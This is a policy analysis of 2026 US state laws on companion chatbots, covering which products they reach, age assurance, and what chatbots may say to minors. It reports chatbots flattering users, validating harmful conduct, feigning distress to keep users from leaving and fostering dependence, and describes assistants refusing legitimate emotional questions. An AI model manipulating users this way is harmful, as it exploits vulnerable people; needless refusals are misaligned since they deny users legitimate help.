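The rules clearly cover the role-play app, which meets all three definitions and fits no exemption. It is less clear whether they cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. It can remember a user and provide company, which suggests it meets California's test. Bot Mutiny found no New York regulation or ruling that settles the matter, but an assistant that answers questions on any subject can't easily use exemptions that require it to keep to a single subject.

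California's law probably does not cover a homework tutor that marks algebra and retains nothing about the student. It may cover the tutor if the developer gives it a name and a personality and lets it remember that the student had a bad week. California's education exemption covers only colleges, so it would not apply to a tutor for schoolchildren. Colorado exempts some school tools, provided they are not designed for emotional companionship. New York has no exemption specifically for education.

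In Colorado, a game character's exemption depends on whether its dialogue stays on the game. The department would also consider whether the chatbot is the main or only component, so a role-play app could not easily avoid the rules by calling itself a game. New York has no game exemption. Its list of unsafe features includes suggesting that the chatbot is a fictional character who is human or alive, which an AI-driven innkeeper in a fantasy game normally does.

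A chatbot that only looks up Bible verses probably can't meet anyone's social needs, so California's law would not cover it. The law probably would cover one that speaks as Jesus and remembers a user's divorce. None of the three laws has an exemption for religion, and a church that offers such a chatbot to the public can be an operator. In Colorado, its developer might argue that the chatbot is excluded because scripture is a narrow topic, but an open-ended conversation about guilt is not a bounded task like checking an order. Users may also bring up thoughts of suicide, and a chatbot that can discuss them would have trouble qualifying for the exclusion.

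### The dispute over general assistants

Technology companies had heavy input into many of the 2026 state bills, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). NPR reports that some of the resulting laws will exempt most of the popular chatbots from the rules. It describes bills in several states, including Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington, as largely modelled on California's SB 243, which consumer advocates see as friendly to industry.

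Which chatbots a bill covers depends more on its wording than on the model behind them. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined a group of similar bills in March 2026 and found that all but Georgia's had a carve-out for web applications that could exempt Google and Meta.

In May 2026 a committee adopted the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), which exempts a chatbot that is a feature within another application, website or program. The exemption does not cover chatbots whose design simulates emotional companionship or encourages emotional dependence, or features of social media platforms. The attorney general's draft rules interpret this language, so at least the main part of it became law.

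On that wording, the clause does not exempt ChatGPT's own app, because the app is not a feature of something else. It might exempt an assistant built into an email program, but it would not exempt Meta's assistant inside Instagram, because Instagram is a social media platform. The clause is also partly circular, because it excludes from the exemption anything that is itself a "conversational artificial intelligence service", the term that the exemptions are supposed to define.

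The draft rules would make this exemption less secure. To judge whether a product simulates companionship, the department would consider whether users can give it a name or backstory, whether it remembers them, and whether its developer promoted or "failed to address" sycophancy. Many assistants have some of these traits. To judge whether the product encourages dependence, the department would consider whether the operator tests its safeguards and fixes the weaknesses it finds. A company might therefore have to do some of the safety work to stay outside the law.

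In *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, an advocate who testified against the bill at the Colorado Capitol called it "worse than doing nothing" and accused large technology companies of promoting similar bills across the country. Cynthia Montoya, the mother of Juliana Peralta, testified alongside the advocate. NPR reports that Montoya had earlier approached Colorado lawmakers, hoping to help design a law to make chatbots safer for minors.

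Industry groups argue for a narrower scope. NetChoice, a technology trade association, asked Colorado to exclude general productivity tools and coding assistants, arguing that the law is mainly about companion-style services. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that definitions that don't distinguish companion services from other chatbots regulate products with a negligible risk of dependence, such as chatbots on shopping sites. Ambrose prefers the approach of the CHAT Act 2.0, a federal bill that sorts chatbots into tiers. In New York, the Business Council objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the state's definitions would cover educational and research tools that help minors.

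The argument about shopping sites is sound, but state laws generally exempt customer service already, and the argument doesn't apply to assistants that will talk about anything. Adam Raine was using ChatGPT before he died. NPR also describes a lawsuit over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, who had developed a relationship with Google's Gemini. Google replied that AI models "are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. No court has decided the allegations in these cases, but they concern products that a companion-only law might not cover. The UK figures mentioned earlier also suggest that such a law would not cover most people who turn to AI for emotional support.

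However, if a broad definition comes with a duty to establish users' ages, people who only want help with a spreadsheet may have to go through an age check too.

### When an operator must treat someone as a minor

States differ on whether a chatbot operator owes a minor's protections to a user who lied about her age but later hints that she is underage. For example, a 15-year-old might sign up with a birth date that makes her 21, then tell the chatbot about her tenth-grade chemistry teacher a few weeks later.

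Under an actual knowledge standard, the duties begin only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. California's SB 243 uses this standard in its provisions for minors. The standard's weakness is that a company can avoid the duties by not asking users their age. It is also unclear whether a company "knows" something that only its software has read.

Most of the companion chatbot laws therefore also apply when the operator has reason to know that a user is a minor. A user's remark about tenth grade counts as evidence, especially if she makes more such remarks or her mother writes to complain. But the operator does not have to look for such clues, so a teenager who never mentions school may go unnoticed.

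Colorado and Georgia require operators to estimate users' ages. Operators in Colorado must use "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods. Georgia requires an estimate only where it is proportionate to the risk that a user will reach features that can produce sexually explicit content. What an operator knows about a user's age still matters even when an estimate is made. Colorado's draft lists ways in which an operator might wilfully disregard evidence that a user is a minor, such as ignoring a parent's complaint, overlooking repeated talk of high school, or using a sign-up form that automatically fills in an adult's birth date.

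Under the text of California's SB 1119 that CalMatters (2026) publishes, operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the main protections for children. The child settings include no persistent memory and a one-hour limit on each session, and an operator may change them only if it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. Even if an operator gives everyone these protections, an adult who wants a companion with persistent memory will still have to show that she is an adult.

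An operator can also exclude minors. In California, it would then have to meet the age requirement and publish a description of how it does so, but most of the other duties would not apply. The California law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties toward children begin on 1 July.

New York combines an actual knowledge standard with a mandatory age check. The two can work together, though the Business Council called them contradictory. An operator may offer the restricted features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a known minor. An operator that never checked therefore can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know the user's age. If the check wrongly clears a 16-year-old and the operator doesn't actually know her age, it has probably complied. If it later learns her age, it must withdraw the features.

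### How operators can establish age

These methods are all forms of age assurance, which ranges from scanning a passport to guessing a user's age from their behaviour. The simplest method is to ask for a birth date, but regulators increasingly reject it. New York lets an operator rely on a user's own statement only if the user says they are a minor.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer must request a signal that places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law then treats the developer as having actual knowledge of that bracket, so a chatbot company does not need to check an identity document or scan the user's face.

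The signal relies on the age entered at setup, so it can be wrong if that age is false or if a child borrows a parent's tablet. Colorado's draft would require operators to use such signals but would not let them wilfully disregard reliable evidence that a signal is wrong. When there is no signal, as may happen in a web browser, California requires the operator to have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor, a standard taken from the state's 2024 social media law. Regulations proposed under that law in May 2026 would accept facial analysis and identity documents but not self-declaration.

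Facial estimation software guesses a person's age from a photo or video. The operator does not need to know who the person is, but the software cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. An operator can reduce the risk of clearing minors by accepting only people who look several years older than 18, but it must then ask more young adults for other proof of age.

An identity document gives a birth date directly. Colorado's draft accepts a scan of a government document if facial recognition matches it to a live photo or video, which makes it harder for a child to use a parent's licence. The operator, or a company it hires, then handles both the document and an image of the user's face. Because some adults have no suitable document, the draft forbids operators from making government identification the only option.

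Developers can also predict age from how people use a product. OpenAI has a system that does this and changes how its models behave according to the inferred age. Colorado's draft would require operators to keep revising their estimates using clues such as account settings, payment methods, behaviour and the content of conversations. Most users don't have to do anything for their age to be predicted, but errors are hard for them to notice. For example, an adult who writes about school because she teaches there could be mistaken for a pupil.

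Few error rates for age checks on chatbots are public. Colorado's draft would require a method to be tested and "reasonably effective", with accuracy in line with industry standards, but it gives no figure. As a rough comparison, the model in the study described earlier judged Reddit writers' ages with about 91% accuracy. But those writers were describing their own lives, and a model might do worse on ordinary requests for recipes or code.

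### An illustrative count of errors

A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users, 10% of whom are minors. Its operator uses a classifier, a program that labels each user as a minor or an adult. The classifier correctly labels 90% of the minors and mislabels 5% of the adults as minors.

The classifier finds 9 million of the 10 million minors. It also flags 5% of the 90 million adults, or 4.5 million people, so a third of the 13.5 million users it flags are adults. The operator could still truthfully describe it as 94.5% accurate.

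A more cautious setting might catch 98% of minors and wrongly flag 15% of adults. The operator would then miss only 200,000 minors, but it would flag 13.5 million adults, more than the 9.8 million minors it caught. The mix of users also matters. If only 2% of users were minors and the classifier kept its original error rates, it would flag 1.8 million minors and 4.9 million adults, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would be adults.

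Both kinds of error cause harm. A minor whom the system misses gets the adult product. In California, an adult mistaken for a minor gets the child settings, or loses access altogether if the app excludes minors. For someone who depends on a companion, the change could resemble the sudden loss that Soulmate's users described. Adults can usually recover the adult version by proving their age, but millions of them may then have to show documents, which the system was designed to avoid.

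Colorado's draft would push operators to be cautious, because they could not treat a user as an adult based on an inconclusive result. That is reasonable if mistaking a minor for an adult is worse than mistaking an adult for a minor, but adults would bear most of the inconvenience.

### Privacy, anonymity and the replies

NetChoice's legal objection is that courts have repeatedly blocked state laws requiring online age verification, including in cases it brought in Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana, because these laws burden adults' and minors' access to lawful speech. Colorado can reply that it requires an estimate of age rather than proof, and that a user identified as a minor can still talk to the chatbot with added protections. It is uncertain whether a court would find that difference large enough to uphold the requirement.

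Privacy is a particular concern with companion chatbots because of what people tell them. Users who value being able to confide without being judged may hold back just after uploading a driving licence. A leak that linked the licence to the conversation would also be worse than a leak of either alone.

Regulators have responded by limiting how operators collect and use the data. New York's law requires operators to offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it, and may not use it for anything else. Colorado's draft has similar limits on collection and reuse. It also accepts zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets someone prove a fact without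 revealing the data behind it. An adult could use verified data to prove that she is over 18 without revealing her name or birth date to the chatbot company.

These safeguards work better for identity documents than for age prediction. Colorado's draft directs operators to collect only what they need for age assurance, but also to keep reassessing age from what users say and do. For a companion app, that means searching intimate conversations for signs that a user is a child. The operator often stores those conversations already, so the search may involve no new collection, but it is still a new use of them. It is also harder for users to avoid revealing their age in conversation, for example by mentioning their parents, than to refuse to upload a passport.

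Ambrose proposes a "trustworthy child flag" that parents could switch on once for each device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag, and users without it would not have to prove their age. This would protect adults' anonymity well, but it would treat every child without a flag as an adult. Many parents may never set one, and some may not know that their child uses chatbots.

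California's device signal is a compromise, since it collects an age for every account but passes only an age bracket to the app. In the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), business groups opposed an earlier version of the bill but welcomed its reuse of this existing signal, which would save companies from building a second system. They also objected that some of the bill's duties appeared to apply to adult users. The final law still lets operators treat adults as children, and operators that doubt their age checks may do so.

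## What a chatbot may not say or do with a minor

California's SB 1119, New York's 2026 law and Connecticut's SB 5 are the strictest state laws. Once an operator has to treat a user as a minor, they limit what its chatbot may say, what it may remember and how long a conversation may last. The Connecticut and New York rules start on 1 January 2027 and California's main duties follow on 1 July, so nobody has yet measured their effects. The evidence for them comes from research on the causes of dependence, nearly all of it on adults.

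### How hard an operator must try

A language model can produce almost any sentence, so no operator can guarantee that its chatbot will never tell a teenager it loves her. In practice, the strictness of a ban therefore depends on how much effort it requires from the operator.

The final text of California's measure, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires "reasonable measures to prevent" the forbidden replies. An operator that tests its safeguards and fixes the faults it finds has probably complied, even if a forbidden reply occasionally gets through. Connecticut's enacted law, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" but doesn't specify whose standards count. Because the industry is so young, operators may largely set their own.

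DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), a law firm's alert from the week after Connecticut's bill passed, quotes a much stricter test that is not in the enacted law. That test would have barred operators from offering minors a companion if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion was capable of, for instance, romantic conversation. Almost any language model would fail it, because almost any model is foreseeably capable of romance if a user pushes hard enough. DLA Piper thought the wording might work as a ban on chatbots for minors. In 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill with a similar test, AB 1064, because he thought it could have that effect.

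Under New York's law, which doesn't mention reasonable effort, an operator may not give minors a feature that "at any point" produces one of the listed outputs. On a literal reading, a single reply could break the law, but the attorney general can issue rules that clarify this.

### The conduct rules in three states

Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the New York bill, developed it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, it targets the ways chatbots stimulate emotional connections with minors. The bill text published by the New York State Senate lists twelve "unsafe" features. The table compares each with the nearest rule in California and Connecticut.

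| New York forbids | Nearest rule in California | Nearest rule in Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or character who is human, alive or feels human emotions | No claims to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion | No claims to be human |
| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure | No romantic interest, and no claims to understand the child through a special relationship | No romantic interaction |
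| Presenting outputs as the chatbot's personal opinions or as emotional appeals | None on opinions | No feigned distress when a user wants to leave |
| Flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | No excessive praise intended to prolong use |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response | None | No prompts to use the chatbot for emotional support, if intended to prolong use |
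| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before | Memory off by default | None |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature | Periodic notices that the chatbot is AI | Notices that the chatbot is AI, and no outputs that contradict them |
| Any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general identifies it in regulations | None | None |
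| Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Similar ban on encouragement | Similar ban on encouragement |
| Encouraging secrecy about the chatbot, self-isolation, or avoiding help from professionals or adults | No encouragement to hide use, and no discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to an adult | Similar, with a ban on outputs designed to isolate users from family or friends |
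| Outputs that put engagement ahead of the safety guardrails | No general rule | No optimising of engagement in disregard of the other bans |
| Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | No obscene or abuse material | No erotic or sexually explicit interaction |

California also requires operators to prevent chatbots from discouraging breaks, encouraging reliance on them for emotional support, or asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. Connecticut has similar clauses. None of these rules mentions login streaks or points, although apps use both to bring people back. DLA Piper quotes Connecticut wording that would have banned rewards on an unpredictable schedule, like those of slot machines, but the enacted law does not include that ban.

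### Claims of feeling, love and special understanding

A user who believes that a chatbot can suffer has a reason to feel guilty about leaving it. California's ban on claims of sentience, consciousness or emotion is meant to prevent this guilt. New York's wording is broader because it covers anything "suggesting" human emotion, which on a strict reading includes "I'm glad you told me".

The trial that varied a chatbot's warmth offers some support for these clauses, but it changed the chatbot's whole manner, so it can't show how much claims of emotion alone mattered. A chatbot that denies having feelings but otherwise acts like a devoted friend may still foster dependence.

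The bans on romance and claims of special understanding address the belief that nobody else can offer what the chatbot does. California forbids "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child", which probably covers a fictional character who flirts. It also forbids the chatbot from claiming to understand the child because of a unique bond between them. New York's clause extends to any personal or professional relationship, so a chatbot that calls itself a minor's friend, coach or teacher would break it.

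Some parents and psychologists would draw the line on romance elsewhere. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 parents and experts in developmental psychology and showed them excerpts from young people's real conversations on Character.AI. Twelve considered romantic role-play conditionally acceptable, depending, for example, on the young person's maturity, the character's age and who was leading the conversation. They thought it could let teenagers rehearse difficult situations, and some compared it to fan fiction or teen romance novels. Another six found it unacceptable for anyone under 18. There was strong agreement that sexually explicit conversation was wrong for all minors.

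The state laws make no such allowance for maturity and treat a crush at 17 like one at 12. This makes them easier to enforce, and software doesn't have to judge how mature a child is. It also gives up any benefit the rehearsal may have. Nobody has measured that benefit, and Yu and colleagues collected opinions rather than testing a design.

Their interviews more directly support the clause on special understanding. Participants worried about replies such as "you are just like me. I relate to you", which they thought could hook users. They preferred a companion that keeps some emotional distance and shows care without giving the illusion that the feeling is mutual.

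### Support, praise and agreement

California's clause on emotional support forbids "encouraging reliance" but not support itself. For example, a chatbot may help a boy calm down before an exam but may not tell him to come back whenever he feels anxious.

The clause targets the habit that forms when each comforting conversation makes the next one more likely. It can stop a chatbot from advertising itself as a source of comfort, but a minor may still come to rely on a chatbot that answers kindly at midnight for three months, even if it never encourages him to. The shift in adults' preferences during the MIT and OpenAI trial suggests that repeated personal conversation may be enough to build the habit.

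The clause on praise changed before the bill became law. The June draft would have banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). The draft defined these as validation that served to increase engagement and was likely to impair the user's autonomy or choices. The final law instead bans "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

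The new wording is easier to apply, because an auditor can compare the praise with what the child did. Calling a routine homework answer "genius" is disproportionate whatever effect it has on the child. But the wording no longer clearly covers agreement. If a girl writes that her friend deserves to have her secrets posted online, a chatbot can agree without praising the girl.

The greater danger may be that chatbots agree with their users too readily. The committee describes a Stanford study in which AI answers validated users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. Someone who uses a chatbot this way may stop trying to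 mend quarrels, lose friends as a result, and then spend more time with the chatbot. The study, at least as the committee reports it, did not follow people long enough to show this.

New York's ban on "flattery or sycophancy" covers agreement but sets no threshold, so operators must decide how much is too much. The people Yu and colleagues interviewed wanted some affirmation. They thought it could build confidence and help young people cope with bullying, especially in response to something the young person had chosen to disclose. They objected when a chatbot affirmed teenagers constantly, told them they were "more mature than other people", or endorsed a harmful idea. One participant cited conversations in which the chatbot kept supporting a teenager's fixation on returning to an ex.

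Connecticut forbids excessive praise only as part of a "manipulative technique" that is "intended to extend interaction". Intent could be hard to prove when a model learned to praise users excessively during training and nobody at the company asked for it.

### Making it hard to leave

The rules against pressuring users to stay have the clearest experimental support. California forbids chatbots from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often. Connecticut's prohibitions include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user tries to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete an account. The farewell experiment showed that such replies keep adults talking. The wellness app Flourish produced none of them, which shows that operators can comply.

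The farewell message that kept people chatting longest hinted that the chatbot had one more thing to say. Connecticut's list of feigned emotions would not cover this hint. The state's separate ban on statements "designed to discourage" breaks might cover it, and so might California's clause, if regulators accept that such a hint discourages users from leaving.

The ban on requests for money addresses the same feeling of obligation. A chatbot may not tell a child that their friendship will end unless she buys it a virtual gift. The companion may still offer purchases, since California's clause covers only those that the chatbot presents as necessary to the relationship.

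### Memory that only a parent can switch on

California requires operators to turn persistent memory off by default for minors. Only a parent with an account linked to the child's can turn it on. Operators may still use stored information that they need for the child's safety, for identifying the user or for preferences such as educational settings.

The rules are looser for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may store their past conversations and let them resume one, provided it doesn't use the records to build a lasting profile. The law also appears to let the operator give this age group full memory by default if it has effective controls to keep its safety measures from weakening. Such controls might stop the chatbot from returning to topics that the operator considers high-risk, or limit the number of turns in a conversation. A 16-year-old could continue last week's conversation about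 a novel, but the chatbot should not use memory to return to a discussion of dieting that the operator had identified as risky.

New York's rule covers fewer kinds of information but has no exception based on age or parents' wishes. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal affairs if it comes from a previous session or if the minor provided it more than 12 hours earlier. For example, a chatbot could remember that a girl likes chess, but it could not ask her on Tuesday about an exam she was dreading on Monday, even if her parents wanted it to.

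When she signed the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about minors' health, LaCasse reports. The clause restricts how chatbots use that information, not whether they store it. It also lacks California's exception for safety. On a strict reading, if a minor mentioned self-harm on Monday, the chatbot could not take it into account on Tuesday. The experts in the study by Yu and colleagues judged risk largely from patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm, and a chatbot can't respond to those patterns if it can't use what the minor said on earlier days. An operator might argue that a separate monitoring system falls outside the clause, and the attorney general could settle the question in regulations.

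Both rules treat memory as a possible cause of dependence. Hochul made a related argument about New York's first companion law, saying that systems that store users' preferences are designed to keep them engaged, according to WSHU (2025). The month-long trial that tested memory in adults gave this idea little support, and nobody has tested its effect on teenagers over a year.

### Time limits

California's default settings limit a minor to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. The time limits are meant to keep chatbots from displacing time with friends, and the notification setting is meant to keep alerts from drawing a minor back after she has stopped.

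A cap of two hours a day still allows 730 hours a year. Two hours is more than four times the daily average of the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial, and some adults in the trial that varied warmth showed possible signs of early dependence after far less use. The cap would limit a teenager who talks to a companion for six hours every night, but most users, including some dependent ones, would never reach it.

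The time limit also applies separately to each operator, so a teenager who has used up her two hours on one app can open a competitor's. The law does not specify how long she must wait between sessions, so she might start a second hour almost immediately.

The best argument for a time limit is that the MIT and OpenAI trial linked daily use to dependence, but this is only a correlation. If loneliness drives both heavy use and dependence, cutting the hours won't address the loneliness. None of the large trials described earlier imposed a time limit on some users and compared them with others.

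The end of a session also needs careful design. SB 1119's one-hour limit has no exception for a child who is upset at minute 59, although the operator's crisis protocol would still apply if she talked about suicide. Participants in the study by Yu and colleagues disliked hard stops and suggested gentler ones, such as having the character time out and hand the user to a neutral "lobby" chatbot that would ask how the conversation had gone. That might make the ending easier, but it would also give the user another chatbot to talk to.

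### Break reminders

The older laws rely mainly on reminders. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind known minors at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York's first companion law also requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a person.

Several newer laws shorten the interval between notices that the chatbot is AI when the user is a minor. Connecticut, Washington and Georgia set it at one hour, while Oregon keeps it at three, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). Connecticut also lets operators keep a written notice on the screen instead. It requires either kind of notice only if a reasonable user would otherwise think the chatbot was human, which excludes many products that people know to be AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB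 5 in Five* suggests that operators may apply the hourly interval to adults too, because a single setting is simpler.

SB 1119 replaces California's required break reminder every three hours with usage reminders and notices that recur "periodically during extended interactions", in language suited to a child. The bill does not delay the repeal of the old rule, but it makes the new notices compulsory only in July 2027, so California appears to have no statutory break reminder for minors in the first half of that year. After that, the default one-hour limit will end most sessions long before a three-hour reminder would have appeared.

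A break reminder interrupts a session that a user might otherwise continue out of habit. A reminder that the chatbot is AI is meant to correct a false belief, so it can do little for a teenager who already knows that it is AI, as many of the young people in the Reddit study did. The trials described earlier tested neither kind of reminder. Reminders are easy to add and probably harmless, but there is no good reason yet to expect much from them.

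### OpenAI's and Meta's own rules

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put safety first, to encourage offline relationships, to treat teenagers as teenagers and to be transparent. OpenAI consulted the American Psychological Association on an early draft.

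OpenAI's updated principles are more specific about dependence. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. These rules match several of California's clauses and apply wherever ChatGPT is available. ChatGPT also shows break reminders, and parents with linked accounts can set Quiet Hours, but OpenAI announced no daily limit like California's.

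A principle in the Model Spec describes how a model is meant to behave, but the model may not always follow it. OpenAI has begun to publish tests of how its models perform with teenagers. The areas it lists include self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, but not emotional dependence. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often ChatGPT encourages a teenager to rely on it emotionally.

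Meta's rules have changed more sharply. Its internal standards once permitted romantic interactions with children, and the company removed those passages after criticism, as *Deeplearning.ai*'s 

*Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) described a Meta system in which teenagers could talk only to a limited group of AI characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. An April update to the same page did not mention an end to the pause.

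Teenagers can still use Meta's general assistant. Parents can limit their total time on the app to as little as 15 minutes a day. That is far stricter than California's cap, but it applies only if a parent sets it. Meta modelled its assistant's replies to teenagers on film ratings for ages 13 and over. These ratings suit sexual and violent content better than dependence, because a line that is acceptable in a film for 13-year-olds, such as a lonely friend begging the hero not to leave, affects a child differently when a chatbot says it every night.

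### One message, three replies

Suppose that a 15-year-old writes to her companion, "you're the only one who gets me."

An engaging reply to a minor might be, "I get you in a way nobody else does. I missed you today, and I hate it when you go. Whenever you're sad, come to me first." The first sentence claims a special understanding, which California forbids. The second claims emotions, which both California and New York forbid, and makes leaving feel unkind. The last encourages the minor to rely on the chatbot for support. Connecticut's clauses on emotional support and isolation could also apply if the state can show the necessary intent or design.

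A better reply would be: "It sounds as if people haven't been listening to you. I'm an AI, so I can't know you the way a friend can, but I can help you think it through. What happened? Has anyone understood even part of this before?" This addresses what she wrote without agreeing that only the chatbot understands her, and it points her towards other people. It complies with California's clauses and probably with New York's, although a cautious lawyer might ask whether the last question goes beyond "a direct response to a user prompt".

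That lawyer might prefer a third reply: "I am an AI and cannot provide emotional support. Please talk to a trusted adult." This reply breaks none of the clauses, but it may end the conversation with a girl who has just indicated that she has no adult she trusts.

### Vague words and cold replies

The laws don't define several of their most important terms. SB 1119 doesn't define "excessive" praise or "reliance". Many replies will fall between ordinary courtesy, such as "you can tell me more if you like", and something close to encouraging reliance, such as "you can always tell me anything". The Future of Privacy Forum makes the same complaint about Connecticut's phrase "inappropriate emotional dependence". Its analyst Justine Gluck told Levy that New York's law raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

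New York's wording creates the most difficulty. An expert in the study by Yu and colleagues recommended that a chatbot respond to a painful disclosure by saying it was sorry to hear it, then asking whether the young person had talked to an adult or friend. "I'm sorry" suggests an emotion, and the follow-up might count as an unsolicited question about feelings. A court would probably not punish this reply, but an operator can't be sure of that when deciding how to train its model.

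The Business Council argued that an earlier version of New York's bill would prohibit "standard, beneficial AI behavior". The council represents companies that would bear the cost, but its concern is reasonable. When operators face penalties for replies that are too warm but not for replies that are too cold, they have a reason to choose the third reply.

A chatbot can refuse emotional topics and still be unsafe. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, an undated review from before Meta introduced its parental controls, found that Meta's assistant refused legitimate questions about friendships, growing up and emotional support, but engaged with hate speech and behaviour associated with eating disorders.

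Participants in the study by Yu and colleagues also feared that a flat refusal would frustrate teenagers or send them elsewhere for the same content. In the trial that varied warmth, adults preferred the warm versions to the cold ones most strongly at the start. If teenagers react similarly, coldness would put them off most at first contact, when a child in trouble is deciding whether to say more. It is unknown whether that child would then turn to a parent, a less careful app or nobody.

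California's law gives operators more room to respond sympathetically to minors. It requires reasonable measures, permits emotional support, and states that the conduct rules do not prohibit age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances. New York's law has no equivalent assurance. The state's attorney general could provide one by giving examples of acceptable responses, so that operators need not treat every expression of sympathy to a minor as a legal risk.

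## Whether minors should be kept off companion chatbots altogether

The state laws described so far let minors use companion chatbots but restrict what they may do. Common Sense Media, some psychiatrists and a bipartisan group of US senators want to keep everyone under 18 off companion chatbots.

### Banning a product or banning its features

A ban on features lets a 15-year-old keep talking to her favourite character but stops it from telling her that it loves her, while a ban on the product takes the character away. News reports sometimes confuse the two. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) said that New York's S 9051 bars companions for users under 18, but the bill only lists features that operators must withhold from them.

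Product bans are rare in state law. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a bill tracker from the consumer group Public Citizen, listed only one bill up to late June 2026 that would have kept minors off chatbots in general. That bill, Minnesota's HF 1991, failed. The closest measure to become law was a New York ban on companion chatbots for minors on social media platforms. A few states were also considering a moratorium on companion chatbots in toys.

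### The argument for exclusion

In a 2025 assessment of companion chatbots, including Character.AI and Replika, Common Sense Media concluded that minors should not use them. Its chief executive, James Steyer, said the chatbots are "designed to create emotional attachment and dependency", according to *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’*. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) called on governments worldwide to ban companion products for anyone under 18. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill sponsored mainly by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would impose such a ban nationally.

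The case for exclusion rests on four claims:

1. Companions pose serious risks to minors.
2. Safeguards cannot reduce those risks enough.
3. Exclusion can be enforced.
4. The benefits that minors would lose are smaller than the harm they would avoid.

### How serious the risks are

The most persuasive evidence for keeping minors off companion chatbots is the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Megan Garcia told senators that the chatbots her son used were built to gain his trust and had replaced his human relationships, K-12 Dive reports. The Psychiatric Times article suggests how this could happen: a chatbot that mirrors a user's emotions and tends to agree can reinforce dangerous thinking that a friend might have interrupted.

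These cases cannot show how often companion chatbots cause serious harm, or even that the chatbots caused these deaths. The large trials did not include minors.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the trials were far too small to detect rare disasters. Suppose companions caused one extra suicide a year for every 100,000 teenage users. A trial of 2,000 teenagers would almost certainly record none, but 10 million users would suffer 100 extra deaths a year. The true rate could be zero, but the existing research can't rule out a rate like this. JCOTS adds that legislators who waited for better evidence on social media acted too late.

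This is a good reason to act before the science is settled, but it doesn't show that minors should be kept out. JCOTS found documented harm among adults as well as minors. Its six principles for legislation include mitigating extreme harms for all users and targeting design features, and none calls for excluding minors.

### Whether safeguards can do enough

Character.AI tried parental controls and stricter content filters before it closed open-ended chat to minors, according to The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026). JCOTS concluded that voluntary commitments by social media companies had been largely ineffective. Senator Blumenthal reached the same conclusion when the GUARD Act was in committee, saying "I'm done with 'trust us'" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*).

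But most of these failures happened while safeguards were voluntary. The strictest state rules start in 2027, so it is too early to say they don't work. MacKenzie's *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, found that existing and proposed safeguards rely mainly on age gates and parental controls, and that few address the design of the models. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *False GUARD* suggests that AI systems may one day protect minors better than any regulation could, but parents can't rely on that forecast when deciding what a child may use now.

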